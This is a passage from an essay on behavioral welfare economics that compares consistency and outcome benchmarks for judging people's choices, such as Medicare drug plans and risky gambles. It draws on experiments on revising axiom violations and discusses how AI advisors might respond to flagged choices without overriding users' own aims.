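| Abaluck and Gruber, brand identified by name | 19.6% | 16.4% |

Abaluck and Gruber think their rivals' figures vary so much because those figures include a brand's general popularity as a benefit to everyone who chooses it. If half of all customers pick one of 20 brands, the model implies that this brand is excellent and that the other half made a serious mistake by choosing another, even though the rivals are defending people's choices.

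Abaluck and Gruber instead tried to measure the reasons one at a time. When they looked only at the 93% of people who never ordered drugs by mail, the loss barely changed. Accounting for nearby pharmacies changed it by $1 a person, and accounting for drugs that require the insurer's approval in advance had almost no effect. They too quickly dismissed the convenience of having the same insurer as one's spouse, which they said had no direct benefits. A couple with one insurer has less paperwork all year. But such conveniences seem unlikely to be worth hundreds of dollars to most people.

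The evidence therefore supports Abaluck and Gruber's claim that many people overpaid, but the size of the loss is uncertain. Their best estimate fell from 27% to 19.6%, or $272 a person, once they had complete data. Neither figure justifies telling a particular customer that her loyalty to a company is a mistake. An advisor can tell her that another plan would probably save her $272, and she can decide whether staying with the company is worth that much to her.

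### Fewer violations, larger losses

The two benchmarks can also give conflicting results on whether people are getting better at choosing. Among people who had a dominated plan available within their own brand, the share who chose one fell from 38% in 2006 to 23% in 2010, which is an improvement by a count of violations. But Abaluck and Gruber report that the amount people could have saved by choosing differently grew over time. They attribute most of the growth to changes in the plans on offer and find no sign that people got better at choosing from a given set. Ten people who each overpay by $50 for a dominated plan lose $500 in total, less than one person who overpays by $1,000, but they add more to a count of violations.

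People who passed the test of average cost and variance, meaning that no other plan beat theirs on both measures, also lost money. Abaluck and Gruber estimate their average loss at 10.7% of costs. Many had paid a lot for slightly better protection. Buying protection isn't inconsistent, but this protection wasn't worth the price, judging by the attitude to risk that Abaluck and Gruber estimated from people's choices overall. As with the $300 deductible, the verdict depends on a forecast and on how much the person minds uncertainty.

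### When software gives the advice

Trials of advice help show whether people would act on such verdicts. In a field experiment by Kling and colleagues (2008), which Abaluck and Gruber describe, patients at one hospital received estimates of what each 2007 drug plan would cost them, based on their 2006 prescriptions. They were more likely to switch plans than people who didn't receive the estimates, and they had lower predicted and actual costs. The actual savings show that the forecasts were good enough to be useful.

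*Managing Intelligence* (Gruber, Handel, Kina and Kolstad, 2020) studied software that recommended plans to agents selling Medicare insurance by phone, rather than directly to customers, and found that it improved customers' choices. An agent can ask why a caller wants to stay with a particular company, which claims records don't show, but can also talk the caller out of staying when the reason is good. Lower predicted costs therefore don't prove by themselves that the caller is better off.

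*How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2019) reports a randomized trial of software that helped older people choose a drug plan. One version gave personalized information about the plans, and another added an algorithm's recommendation. The software led people to switch plans more often, save more money, spend longer choosing and feel more satisfied with the process, especially when it included the recommendation.

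Their analysis suggests that the recommendation changed how much people valued different features of a plan, as well as what they knew about them. This makes the switches harder to interpret. People may have switched because they started to count a dollar at the pharmacy as much as a dollar of premium, which would correct the error that Abaluck and Gruber found, or because they deferred to the software, in which case they would have followed a bad recommendation too. To tell these apart, researchers could take several plans with nearly identical predicted costs and recommend one at random. People who were deferring to the software would choose the recommended plan more often than the others, while people who had learned to compare costs would have little reason to favor it.

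## Who is wrongly corrected under each benchmark

Software that steers people toward cheaper insurance will help many who overpay, but it will also press some customers to leave a company they have good reason to keep. Both benchmarks lead to wrong corrections like this, though not for the same people. Suppose 1,000 people use an advisor, and 200 of them have chosen badly by their own standards. The other 800 have chosen well, but 100 of them want something other than the outcome the advisor measures, such as keeping a familiar pharmacist rather than getting the lowest bill.

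An axiom test flags 120 of the 200 people who chose badly and 240 of the 800 who chose well. An outcome test flags 160 of those who chose badly and 80 of those who chose well. All 80 are among the 100 people with other aims. The table is based on the assumption that the 240 people the axiom test wrongly flags are spread evenly over the 800.

| | Users | Axiom test flags | Outcome test flags |
|---|---|---|---|
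| Chose badly by their own standards | 200 | 120 | 160 |
| Chose well, and want the measured outcome | 700 | 210 | 0 |
| Chose well, but have other aims | 100 | 30 | 80 |

A third of the axiom test's flags are correct, compared with two thirds of the outcome test's. The outcome test also finds more of the real mistakes, so on these numbers it is better overall. But it wrongly flags 80 of the 100 people with other aims, while the axiom test wrongly flags 30. A developer who looked only at the average would see that the outcome test wrongly flags 10% of the people who chose well, and would miss that it wrongly flags 80% of those with other aims.

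The outcome test will also wrongly flag the same 80 people every year for as long as their aims stay the same. By contrast, if the axiom test's false alarms come from random slips, someone who chose well has a 30% chance of being flagged each year and about a 3% chance of being flagged three years in a row.

When mistakes are rarer, a larger share of each test's flags are wrong. If only 50 of the 1,000 had chosen badly, and the tests were otherwise as accurate as before, about one in ten of the axiom test's flags would be right, and one in three of the outcome test's. False alarms will therefore make up a larger share of flags for an advisor that checks everyone than for one that checks only people who already suspect a problem.

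A flag does little harm until someone acts on it. Acting on it can go wrong even when the flag is right, because an axiom violation doesn't show which of two conflicting choices was the mistake. A system that overruled one of the two choices at random would fix about 60 of the 120 real mistakes that the axiom test found. The other 300 people the test flagged would lose a choice that suited them.

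The advisor could instead act only when both tests flag the same person. If the tests err independently within each group, this rule will flag 96 of the people who chose badly and 24 of those who chose well, so four in five flags will be correct. But it will miss more than half of the people who chose badly, and all 24 people it wrongly flags will still be people with other aims.

### When a shortage of cash looks like inconsistency

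An axiom test's false alarms probably aren't spread evenly, because some people's circumstances change more between choices than others' do. Suppose a tenant is $50 short on her rent and will owe a $30 late fee if she doesn't pay today. She takes $50 today over $55 in four weeks, but chooses $55 in eight weeks over $50 in four weeks.

Economists call this pattern present bias, or giving extra weight to whatever happens now. It breaks time consistency, the rule that moving both dates by the same amount shouldn't change the choice. But the $50 today also saves the tenant a $30 late fee, so it is worth $80 to her. A budgeting app that judged her impulsive and made her wait for the $55 would cost her $25. An outcome test would make the same error unless it counted late fees as well as the two payments.

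Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, tested whether being short of cash changes people's choices in this way. They randomly assigned 3,821 Americans with household incomes of $40,000 or less to take an online survey shortly before or shortly after payday. The median bank balance was about a third lower in the group surveyed before payday.

In one task, participants divided $500 between an early check and a later one that paid interest. The researchers would mail the early check either that day or four weeks later. When it would be mailed that day rather than in four weeks, the after-payday group put about $5 less into it, while the before-payday group put about $5 more. The groups' responses differed by $10.60, so the before-payday group, who were short of cash, looked more present-biased.

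Another task used work instead of money. Participants chose between a shorter survey due within 5 days and a 30-minute survey due within 35 days, and then made the same choice with deadlines of 90 and 120 days. Both groups were more inclined to put off the work when the early deadline was close, and the researchers found no difference between them. If being short of cash had weakened people's self-control, the before-payday group should have put off more work too.

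Carvalho and colleagues therefore suggest that the before-payday group wanted the early check because they couldn't easily borrow. Their credit card data weakly support this. The payday effect was clear among people without a card. It was half as large and not statistically significant among people with one, but the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

In *Scarcity and Cognitive Function around Payday*, Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues propose instead that money worries take up more of people's mental capacity as payday approaches. If so, some choices before payday could be real mistakes. Carvalho and colleagues checked this with a test of mental control from an earlier study of Indian sugarcane farmers, who had responded about 19% more slowly before the harvest, when money was short, than after it. The payday study could have detected an effect a tenth as large,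 but it found no difference between the groups, even though the before-payday group reported somewhat more worry about money. The borrowing explanation fits these results better. The results are limited evidence about long-term poverty, because participants were short of money for only days and knew when the shortage would end.

Some participants also took the test that Choi and colleagues had used with Dutch households, in which a coin toss decides the payoff. The average CCEI was 0.85 in both groups. A shortage of cash affected time consistency but had no visible effect on compliance with GARP. This makes sense, because an urgent bill makes money today more valuable than money next month, but doesn't make money that depends on heads more valuable than money that depends on tails. Testers who don't want to penalize people for being short of cash should be most careful with choices between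 dates.

### Paternalism about means and about ends

Paternalism about means overrules how someone pursues a goal, while paternalism about ends overrules the goal itself. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe American visitors to Britain who look left and step into traffic coming from the right. Pulling one of them back is paternalism about means, because the visitor wants to cross the street alive. Infante and colleagues give an example of paternalism about ends, in which a parent limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The child isn't making a mistake, since the chocolate is as enjoyable as it looks, but the parent puts health ahead of enjoyment.

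A tester can use the coherence benchmark to find contradictions in people's choices without deciding what anyone should want. A miser and a philanthropist can both pass GARP. This neutrality is an advantage, but it lasts only while the tester just reports contradictions. To correct one, someone must decide which choice to overrule, and that usually means deciding between ends. In the snack experiment, keeping the apple chosen after lunch favors health, while keeping the Mars bar chosen at five o'clock favors pleasure. A programmer who wrote the rule "when choices conflict, keep the one made after lunch" would be choosing health as an end for every user, even though the program never mentions it.

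The outcome benchmark sets the goal openly. If an advisor tells a customer that it ranks plans by yearly cost, she can answer that she cares more about her pharmacist. With the after-lunch rule, she may never learn that there is anything to dispute. But announcing a goal doesn't make it hers, and the 80 people in the example will still get the wrong advice unless they notice the goal, realize that it isn't theirs, and have a way to change it.

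Developers can reduce the problem by measuring something that serves many ends. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, the economist Sugden gives the example of a 30-year-old choosing a pension. She doesn't know whether at 80 she will want to take a cruise, pay for care or leave money to a home for stray dogs, but a larger pension would help with any of these. A financial adviser can therefore tell her that a larger pension is in her interest without judging what matters in her life. Sugden adds the condition that other things are equal, but they often aren't, because a larger pension usually means saving more now. A mother who would rather spend that money on her child's schooling has an aim that the size of her pension doesn't measure.

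### Better off "as judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein tried to avoid imposing ends on people. In their book *Nudge*, they say their policies should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Like other behavioral welfare economists, they take this to mean what people would have chosen if they had reasoned perfectly.

Thaler and Sunstein illustrate their approach with a cafeteria whose director must decide what to put at the front of the counter. Customers tend to take whatever is most prominent, so their choices depend on where she puts the food, and she can't simply give them what they would have chosen on their own. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she can't avoid influencing customers and should arrange the food to make them better off.

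Thaler and Sunstein are right that a cafeteria director can't avoid influencing her customers, but that doesn't mean each customer has a true preference for her to discover. Infante and colleagues argue that Thaler and Sunstein, like many behavioral economists, implicitly picture a rational agent inside each person, whose consistent preferences would show if psychology didn't interfere.

To test this idea, they imagine a customer called Joe, who takes cake when cake is at the front and fruit when fruit is. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but no limits on his intelligence, memory, information or self-control, and whose choices are supposed to reveal Joe's true preference. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not settle how much health is worth how much enjoyment. If they don't, SuperReasoner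 can take whichever is at the front without making any error in reasoning, which means Joe has no true preference between cake and fruit.

If a fully rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to rank cake and fruit, arbitrarily if necessary. Infante and colleagues argue that nobody could discover which ranking he would pick, and that it would hardly count as Joe's own preference.

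The dispute has consequences for people who can't speak for themselves. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered survey questions about risky treatments, but some of the answers conflict. The proposal is to fit a psychological model to the answers, remove the parts that represent bias, and choose the treatment that ranks highest in the corrected model.

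Suppose an operation has a 60% chance of improving a patient's health by 10 points and a 40% chance of worsening it by 10 points. The fitted model shows that the patient counts losses double, so the operation is worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 × 0.4 × 10 = −2, and she would refuse it. If the doctor treats the double weight as a bias and removes it, the value becomes 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2, and the doctor operates. The correction is right if the survey's wording made losses seem worse than she would find them, but wrong if she dreads ending up worse than she is now. Her answers alone may not show which is true.

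Bleichrodt and his coauthors prefer to interview patients and let them reconsider conflicting answers, and offer the correction for cases where that is impossible. The doctor still has to decide in those cases, but the corrected model's estimate depends on a disputed theory of bias, so the doctor shouldn't present it to the family as what the patient wanted.

Sunstein replies to such criticism, in Sugden's paraphrase, that many errors are so obvious and harmful that nobody needs a precise definition of error before acting. This is a good reply for the visitor stepping into traffic and the household paying too much for electricity, but it doesn't help with the cake, where nobody can say what Joe has got wrong. The argument about SuperReasoner shows that some inconsistent choices have no true preference behind them, but it doesn't show that people never make mistakes.

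### Relying on choices that don't conflict

Bernheim and Rangel propose a way to judge people's welfare from their choices without assuming any hidden preferences. An option *x* counts as better than *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. In symbols,

$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \notin C(X,d)\ \text{whenever}\ x \text{ and } y \text{ are both in } X.$$

Here *X* is the set of options, and *d* is anything else about the situation that may affect the choice but not what the options are worth, such as their order on a counter. *C* gives the options the person is willing to choose. When choices conflict, the criterion yields no verdict.

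The earlier car buyer picks B over A, C over B, and A over C. Suppose she picks C when all three cars are for sale. She never picks B when C is available, or A when B is available, so the criterion ranks C above B and B above A. It doesn't rank A against C, because she picks A when only those two are for sale and C when all three are. An advisor could safely steer her away from B when C is for sale, but should say nothing about A versus C.

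These rankings can never form a cycle. If they did, she would never pick any option in the cycle when a particular other one was available, so she would pick nothing when offered all of them. This argument requires knowing, or predicting reliably, what she would do with the full set. An advisor who knew only her three choices between pairs would find that each car was worse than another.

Under the criterion, no option in a set can count as better than the one a person picked. An advisor that used only this criterion would therefore raise no false alarms among the 1,000 users, but it would also miss all 200 real mistakes.

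Bernheim and Rangel call a choice "suspect" if the person misunderstood the options, and they set such choices aside. They define a mistake as a suspect choice that conflicts with one that isn't suspect. For example, the visitor who steps into traffic doesn't notice the cars, and she behaves differently when she notices them. Evidence that a choice is suspect can come from a brain scan, a simple test of knowledge or the person's own statement that they overlooked something.

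The more choices a tester excludes as suspect, the fewer conflicts remain and the more verdicts the criterion can give. Whoever decides which choices are suspect therefore has a lot of control over how much the advisor corrects. The after-lunch rule, for example, in effect treats a hungry worker's choice of a Mars bar as suspect, even though he knows what a Mars bar is. Bernheim and Rangel's standard requires evidence that he misunderstood his options. Without that evidence, both choices count and the advisor has no verdict.

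Bernheim and Rangel object to settling the matter by asking the worker which choice he stands by, because his answer would be one more choice made at a particular time. He might stand by the apple if the advisor asks after lunch and by the Mars bar if it asks at five. This is a serious problem for endorsed corrections, because an advisor that always asks at the same time of day could get a consistent answer that the worker would reject a few hours later.

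For people whose choices are nearly all suspect, such as those with dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people with sound judgment. There may be no better option. But an advisor that did this for everyone would replace unusual aims with common ones, which is how the 80 false alarms arise.

### Mistakes about facts

Sugden, who with Infante and Lecouteux attacked the idea of a hidden rational agent, accepts part of this approach. He had called the basic criterion "rather unhelpful" but now says this was unfair, because the criterion doesn't assume a hidden agent. He still objects to the way its supporters set choices aside. According to Sugden, Bernheim later defended the method by saying that it corrects only errors of fact or logic and leaves people's direct judgments about what they want alone.

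The coherence and outcome benchmarks give the same answer in easy cases. In one of Bernheim's examples, Norma has heard that a yellow box contains pears and a red box contains apples. She misremembers and takes the yellow box, expecting bananas. If she had looked inside both boxes, she would have taken the red one. Sugden accepts that the red box is better for her.

They disagree about an experiment on compound interest that Bernheim ran with two colleagues. Participants valued the same investment twice, once knowing the final payout and once knowing only the interest rate. Suppose the investment is $100 at 7% a year for ten years, which grows to about $197. Norma says it is worth $130 to her today when she knows the payout, but $110 when she knows only the rate. If a test shows that she doesn't understand compound interest, the researchers treat $130 as correct and $110 as a mistake.

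Sugden replies that payouts and interest rates are like two languages for describing the same investment, and that neither is more correct. Norma's poor score shows that she can't translate between them, but it doesn't show that she understands her own wishes better in one than in the other. She may never have worked out a payout to be mistaken about. He calls it "rationalistic elitism" to infer from her ignorance of the mathematics that her everyday decisions are wrong.

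Bernheim's side is stronger in this case because Norma will eventually spend the dollars she receives. If she thinks that 7% for ten years will give her $170, she is wrong about what she will be able to buy. But Sugden is right that failing a mathematics test doesn't prove she believes this. An advisor could show her the rate and the payout together and ask again. If she then says $130, the advisor has good reason to treat $110 as a mistake, but if she says $110 or something in between, the advisor has no basis for insisting on $130.

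The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, who also oppose this kind of paternalism, argue that outsiders rarely know enough to correct people, partly because people have their own ways of managing their weaknesses. Suppose a man keeps $2,000 in savings at 1% interest while owing $2,000 on a credit card at 20%. This costs him $380 a year, so either benchmark would probably flag him. But he may know that if he paid off the card with his savings, he would soon run up the same debt again and have no savings left. The advisor shouldn't assume that this is his reason, since $380 is a lot to pay for self-control and he may never have worked out the cost. It can tell him the figure and let him decide whether it's worth it.

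### One model for millions of people

If an advisor using the outcome test from the example served 10 million people instead of 1,000, it would find 1.6 million real mistakes and raise 800,000 false alarms. The proportions would be the same, but getting a different opinion would be harder.

Suppose half of a country's human advisors judge choices by cost and would wrongly flag 80 of the 100 people with other aims. The other half judge by what those 100 people care about and would wrongly flag 560 of the 700 people who care about cost. If each person sees a random advisor each year, about 320 people will be wrongly flagged annually, four times as many as with a single model that judges by cost. The single model wrongly flags the same 80 people every year, whereas someone who chose well and sees a new random advisor each year has only about a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged five years in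 a row.

A single model may therefore make fewer errors in total while concentrating them on a minority. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each false alarm does. If people only have to spend a minute dismissing a message, 80 false alarms are clearly better than 320. But if the system switches people's plans automatically, the same people will lose out every year, and a count of errors won't show it.

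Scale also changes how the coherence benchmark affects people's goals. A thousand human advisors who find the same conflict between an apple and a Mars bar will settle it in different ways, and some will leave it alone, but a model with one rule will push everyone in the same direction. With millions of users, the after-lunch rule would amount to a public health policy, though nobody had proposed or debated it as one.

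The developer of a widely used model can measure the model's false alarms far better than a single human advisor can measure their own. It could interview 1,000 randomly chosen users whom the outcome test had flagged. About 333 of them would have chosen well, and by asking what they cared about, the developer would learn that they all had aims the test didn't measure. It could then change the test for everyone at once.

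The developer needs to hold these interviews before the advisor changes anyone's choices. If the advisor has already moved the 80 people to the cheapest plan, its records will show them choosing by cost like everyone else, and the test will seem to have no false alarms.

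## What an AI advisor should do with a flagged choice

Developers can use interviews to learn how often an advisor's flags are wrong, but the advisor still has to respond to each flag. It can say nothing, ask a question, show the user the conflict, give a forecast, set a default or decline to act. These responses are listed from least to most constraining for the user, and the more constraining ones should require stronger evidence.

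Suppose Ruth uses an AI advisor that also places orders for her pension savings. In March she chose a cautious fund over a growth fund. In April the advisor described the same two funds with the same odds but in different words, and she chose the growth fund.

### Six responses and the evidence for each

The advisor should say nothing about a weak flag. Under the coherence benchmark, a flag is weak if an occasional slip could have produced it, or if the records leave out something that might explain the choice. Under the outcome benchmark, a flag is weak if the predicted loss is small compared with the usual error in the prediction. An advisor whose cost forecasts are typically off by $100 has no reason to mention a predicted saving of $15.

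A reasonable suspicion is enough to justify a question. If Ruth says that in March she expected to need the money soon for her mother's care, her two choices no longer conflict. Under the outcome benchmark, asking people what they value about a plan can identify those who want something other than the lowest bill. The advisor should ask before it gives a verdict, because someone who has just heard that she is overpaying may be embarrassed to mention that she likes her pharmacist.

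The advisor should first check that the options were the same to Ruth, and repeat one of the questions to rule out a slip. It should then show her the two choices side by side and let her change either, both or neither. For most axioms, a violation can't justify more than this, because it doesn't show which choice to change. An outcome benchmark can also reveal a conflict, between a choice and a goal that the user has stated, such as when a customer says she wants the cheapest plan and then picks one that costs $272 more.

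A forecast tells the user something she may not know. The advisor therefore needs evidence that its predictions have been accurate for people like her and that they describe what each option would cause. A low CCEI can't provide this evidence because it doesn't measure losses. The advisor also can't make up for a poor forecast by hedging it. *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team, a company that applies behavioral science to policy, cites evidence that people trust a language model's answer more when it includes caveats, even if the answer is inaccurate.

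Users may reject a good forecast. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes interviews in which Zhang and Abaluck (2016) helped people with Medicare drug insurance find their cheapest plan on the program's website. Few wanted to switch. Some said a relative had chosen their current plan, while others were satisfied enough and feared that the new one would turn out worse for some unforeseen reason. That fear is sensible if the website leaves out things that matter to them. But deferring to a relative's choice doesn't show that the plan suits them, so an advisor could reasonably offer to send the relative the figures.

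Sunstein has proposed AI "choice engines" that would recommend products to consumers and leave them free to choose something else. How much such a tool should rely on defaults, which take effect unless the user refuses them, depends on what happens to the users for whom a default is wrong.

The outcome test in the earlier example flagged 160 people who had chosen badly and 80 who had chosen well. Suppose switching plans would save each of the 160 people $200, but would cost each of the 80 something worth $300 to them. If the advisor gives a forecast, and half of the 160 and a tenth of the 80 switch, the total benefit is

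$$80 \times \$200 - 8 \times \$300 = \$13{,}600.$$

If the advisor makes switching the default, and nine in ten people in each group go along with it, the benefit is

$$144 \times \$200 - 72 \times \$300 = \$7{,}200.$$

The default corrects almost twice as many mistakes as the forecast but does about half as much good overall. With these numbers, it would beat the forecast only if each wrongly corrected person lost less than $200. A developer therefore needs to know both how many false alarms there are and how much they cost people before setting a default. Among the axioms, only dominance can justify a default, because when a choice violates it, the advisor knows which option is worse and that nobody benefits from that option.

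Declining to act is the most restrictive response, because the user must find another way to do what she wants. It is justified when the predicted loss is large and hard to reverse and the user has probably misunderstood a fact, as when she asks the advisor to send her savings to an account that shows clear signs of fraud. When her instructions are inconsistent, the advisor should decline only if it can't follow both. If she has told it never to put more than half her savings in stocks and now orders it to put everything in a stock fund, it should wait until she says which instruction stands. Waiting can also lose her money, for example if she is trying to sell during a crash and prices keep falling.

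### Gilboa's test

For most flags, then, the advisor has to rely on the user to decide whether the choice was a mistake. Gilboa (2010), in *Questions in Decision Theory*, defines rationality by the person's own judgment. Behavior is rational for her if she does not wish to change it after seeing an analysis of it. It is irrational if the analysis makes her regret it, as might happen when a decision theorist points out that her preferences form a cycle.

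The analysis must not include new facts. If Ruth leaves the growth fund because she learns that it charges 2% a year, her April choice was uninformed but may still have been rational. If she leaves it because she realizes that both descriptions were of the same fund, her earlier choices were irrational by her own standards. Both changes are endorsed corrections, but only the second is evidence that she accepts the axiom.

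Gilboa wants to use the test to decide what economists should do about people who violate their axioms. If people regret the violation once they understand it, teaching them the theory will help them. If it doesn't bother them and they keep choosing the same way, the theory has failed as a guide for them, and economists should revise it. The answer may vary by population and axiom, so he thinks researchers should find it by experiment.

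Gilboa acknowledges that his definition of rationality has an odd consequence. Suppose a theorist explains the independence rule to two people who gave Allais's pattern of answers. If one understands it and wants to change her answers, her original choices were irrational, while the other counts as rational because he doesn't follow the explanation and changes nothing. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, objects that the definition makes stubborn people more rational than thoughtful ones.

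The objection is fair if we use the test to grade people, but weaker if we use it to guide advisors. If a user doesn't understand why her choices conflict, she hasn't endorsed a correction for the advisor to act on. The advisor still has to check whether she rejected the argument or didn't follow it, which it can do by asking her to apply the rule to a new example. If she gets it wrong, it can explain again.

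Gilboa also describes a later refinement, developed with colleagues. A decision is objectively rational if one could convince any reasonable person that it is right, and subjectively rational if nobody can convince the person who made it that it is wrong. An advisor could use the first standard to set defaults and the second to decide when to leave a choice alone. For example, it could make the cheaper of two identical electricity plans the default, because any reasonable person would agree to pay less. It could leave Ruth in her cautious fund if no argument would change her mind, even if her reasons wouldn't convince anyone else.

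### What people do when they see the conflict

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran a version of Gilboa's test with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They first used colored circles to explain six axioms as rules, and asked participants whether they wanted each rule to make a choice for them. For example, someone who accepted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C would get A if a question offering A or C counted for payment. The participants then chose between gambles. Whenever their choices broke a rule they had accepted, they saw the conflict on screen and could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

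About 85% of participants accepted each rule, but this did not make them more likely to follow it. People who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Of 468 violations by people who had accepted the rule, participants resolved 47% by changing their choices and 13% by dropping the rule. They left 37% as they were, and the rest were mixtures. Results varied greatly between rules:

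| Rule | Accepted it at first | Later changed their choices | Later dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same question comes up again | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Don't switch between two options because a third one disappears | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Don't switch because a prize that both gambles share has changed | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
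| Don't switch because both gambles now carry the same added risk | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the gamble with better chances | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |

The first column of figures gives the share of participants, and the others give the share of violations. The result for shared prizes, the kind of rule that Savage broke, is based on only 22 violations.

The last rule in the table is a form of dominance. One gamble has better chances than another if, for every sum of money, it is at least as likely to pay more than that sum, and for some sums it is more likely. This rule was the most popular, yet participants were the least likely to change their choices to fit it. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that the last three rules in the table all involve mixing gambles, and that people may not have seen why their choices broke these rules.

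Tiredness may also explain why participants left some conflicts alone. They left them alone 31% of the time at their first opportunity to revise a given axiom and 40% at their last, though this difference could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, refusing a rule cost $1, so more people accepted rules and had more conflicts to review. In that version, the share left alone rose from 33% to 65%. An advisor that reports every small inconsistency will probably get careless answers about the important ones.

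Benjamin and colleagues used choices closer to those a financial advisor deals with. They asked 596 Cornell students to choose between hypothetical retirement investments, and 237 of them repeated the task two to four weeks later. One pair of questions described the same two investments first as a sequence of chances and then as a single set of odds. For example, someone who wins only if two coin tosses both land heads has a 25% chance. Among the students who repeated the task, 26.1% initially gave different answers to the two versions.

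The researchers showed the students both answers and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both questions or to choose differently. Students who were allowed to change their answers could change one, both or neither. When their choices formed a cycle, they could rank the options or decline to. Among students who came back for a second session, inconsistencies between differently worded questions fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4% by the end of that session, and cycles fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

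Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the revisions reduced random error in the students' choices by 70%. They found no systematic change in how much risk the students would accept, although that estimate is imprecise. The revisions also didn't change how often the students broke the rule that a choice shouldn't depend on outcomes that might have happened but didn't. The students may have had a considered reason to reject this rule, and an advisor shouldn't treat breaking it as a mistake.

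The second session partly answers Bernheim and Rangel's objection that a revised choice is just another choice made at a particular time. The students were more consistent after several weeks and repeated reconsideration. But they went through the same procedure both times, so the results don't show what they would have chosen later without it. An advisor could ask Ruth to confirm a large change a week later, without reminding her of its earlier analysis.

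### When people break an axiom on purpose

In a newer experiment, *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Nielsen and Rehbeck. They counted a violation as a mistake if the participant changed the choices to fit the axiom and accepted it in the end, and as intentional if the participant kept the choices and rejected the axiom in the end. About 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional, and 30% were mistakes. Of the roughly half of participants they could classify, 24% never broke an axiom, 24% did so only by mistake, and 52% broke at least one on purpose.

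Some of the difference comes from who could revise. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed conflicts only to people who had initially accepted the axiom, while Herweg and colleagues let everyone revise. Herweg and colleagues also removed the deliberately foolish rules that Nielsen and Rehbeck had included as a check, because sensible axioms may look more attractive next to foolish ones. In their version, the share of people who initially accepted an axiom ranged from about 40% to above 80%.

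They also chose gambles that gave people a reason to break the rules. In this example, a number drawn at random decides which column applies:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30. Gamble 1 has a 42% chance of paying €9, compared with 38% for Gamble 2, so Gamble 1 has better chances overall. But if the last column comes up, someone who picked Gamble 1 gets nothing and knows that Gamble 2 would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with the same odds and smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people chose Gamble 2.

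Gamble 2 is not a dominated option in the sense used so far, since it pays more than Gamble 1 in two of the four columns. Choosing it costs 36 cents on average, which someone might pay to avoid the worst regret. An advisor should mention that Gamble 1 has better odds, but not press further. If Gamble 1 had paid more in every column, the regret argument would have failed, and the advisor could have been much firmer.

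The 47% and 70% figures depend on which gambles the researchers chose. Nielsen and Rehbeck chose theirs to produce many violations, while Herweg and colleagues chose theirs to produce violations that people could defend. Neither figure is an estimate of how often an axiom violation in everyday life is a mistake. An advisor's developer would have to measure that rate among the advisor's own users, on choices they actually face.

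### Reflection or deference

People may revise a choice because they think the experimenter wants them to. Benjamin and colleagues call this the central limitation of all such methods. To measure it, they also let students change pairs of answers that were already consistent. Students who attended both sessions revised 46.0% of inconsistent choices but only 1.9% of consistent ones, so they weren't changing their answers whenever someone asked. They could still have noticed the inconsistency, guessed that it was a mistake and fixed it to look sensible.

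Nielsen and Rehbeck's foolish rules are a better check on this. One of them required anyone who preferred A to B and B to C to prefer C to A. Participants accepted such rules only about 10% of the time. When their choices broke one they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 20% of cases and dropped the rule in 35%.

Some participants had accepted both an axiom and its opposite. They changed their choices to fit the axiom in 40% of violations, and to fit its opposite in 19%. If the 19% reflects a general tendency to obey whatever rule is on the screen, about half of this group's corrections toward the axiom could be deference. Because they accepted contradictory rules, these participants were probably more compliant or more confused than most. Even so, a developer who counted every accepted correction as a real mistake would overstate how many mistakes the advisor had found.

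In an online follow-up, people who did worse on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem were more likely to change their choices to fit the independence rule. Those who changed their choices also decided very quickly. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that this speed could reflect a strong preference for the rule. It could equally mean that people who seldom stop to think accept corrections without thinking about them, so an advisor should be careful with instant agreement.

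Arguments can also lead people away from an axiom. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical gambles like Allais's, then showed each person an argument against their choices. Breaking Savage's rule was still the most common pattern afterward. Herweg and colleagues cite later experiments with real payoffs that support this result. In one, 60 of 147 people broke the rule at first. After they read an argument for keeping it, 32 of them obeyed it. The other 87 obeyed the rule at first, and 31 of them switched to the pattern that Allais defended after reading an argument for breaking it. The number of people breaking the rule hardly changed, from 60 to 61.

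An advisor that presented only Savage's argument would have recorded 32 endorsed corrections and concluded that people really wanted to follow the rule. One that presented only Allais's would have recorded 31 in the other direction. Before relying on such corrections, a developer should therefore randomize which argument users see, or show both. Users' agreement is good evidence of what they want if they tend to end up with the same choice whichever argument they see, but it is mostly evidence of persuasion if their choice depends on the argument.

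AI advice can shift people's judgments even when there is nothing to correct. The Behavioural Insights Team describes a study in which people judged faces designed to be evenly split between happy and sad, and called them sad 53% of the time. An AI model trained on those answers called them sad 65% of the time, and people who received its advice then did so 61% of the time. Advice from other people did not have this effect. If the model's developers had treated the new answers as endorsed corrections, they would have counted the model's bias as evidence that it was right.

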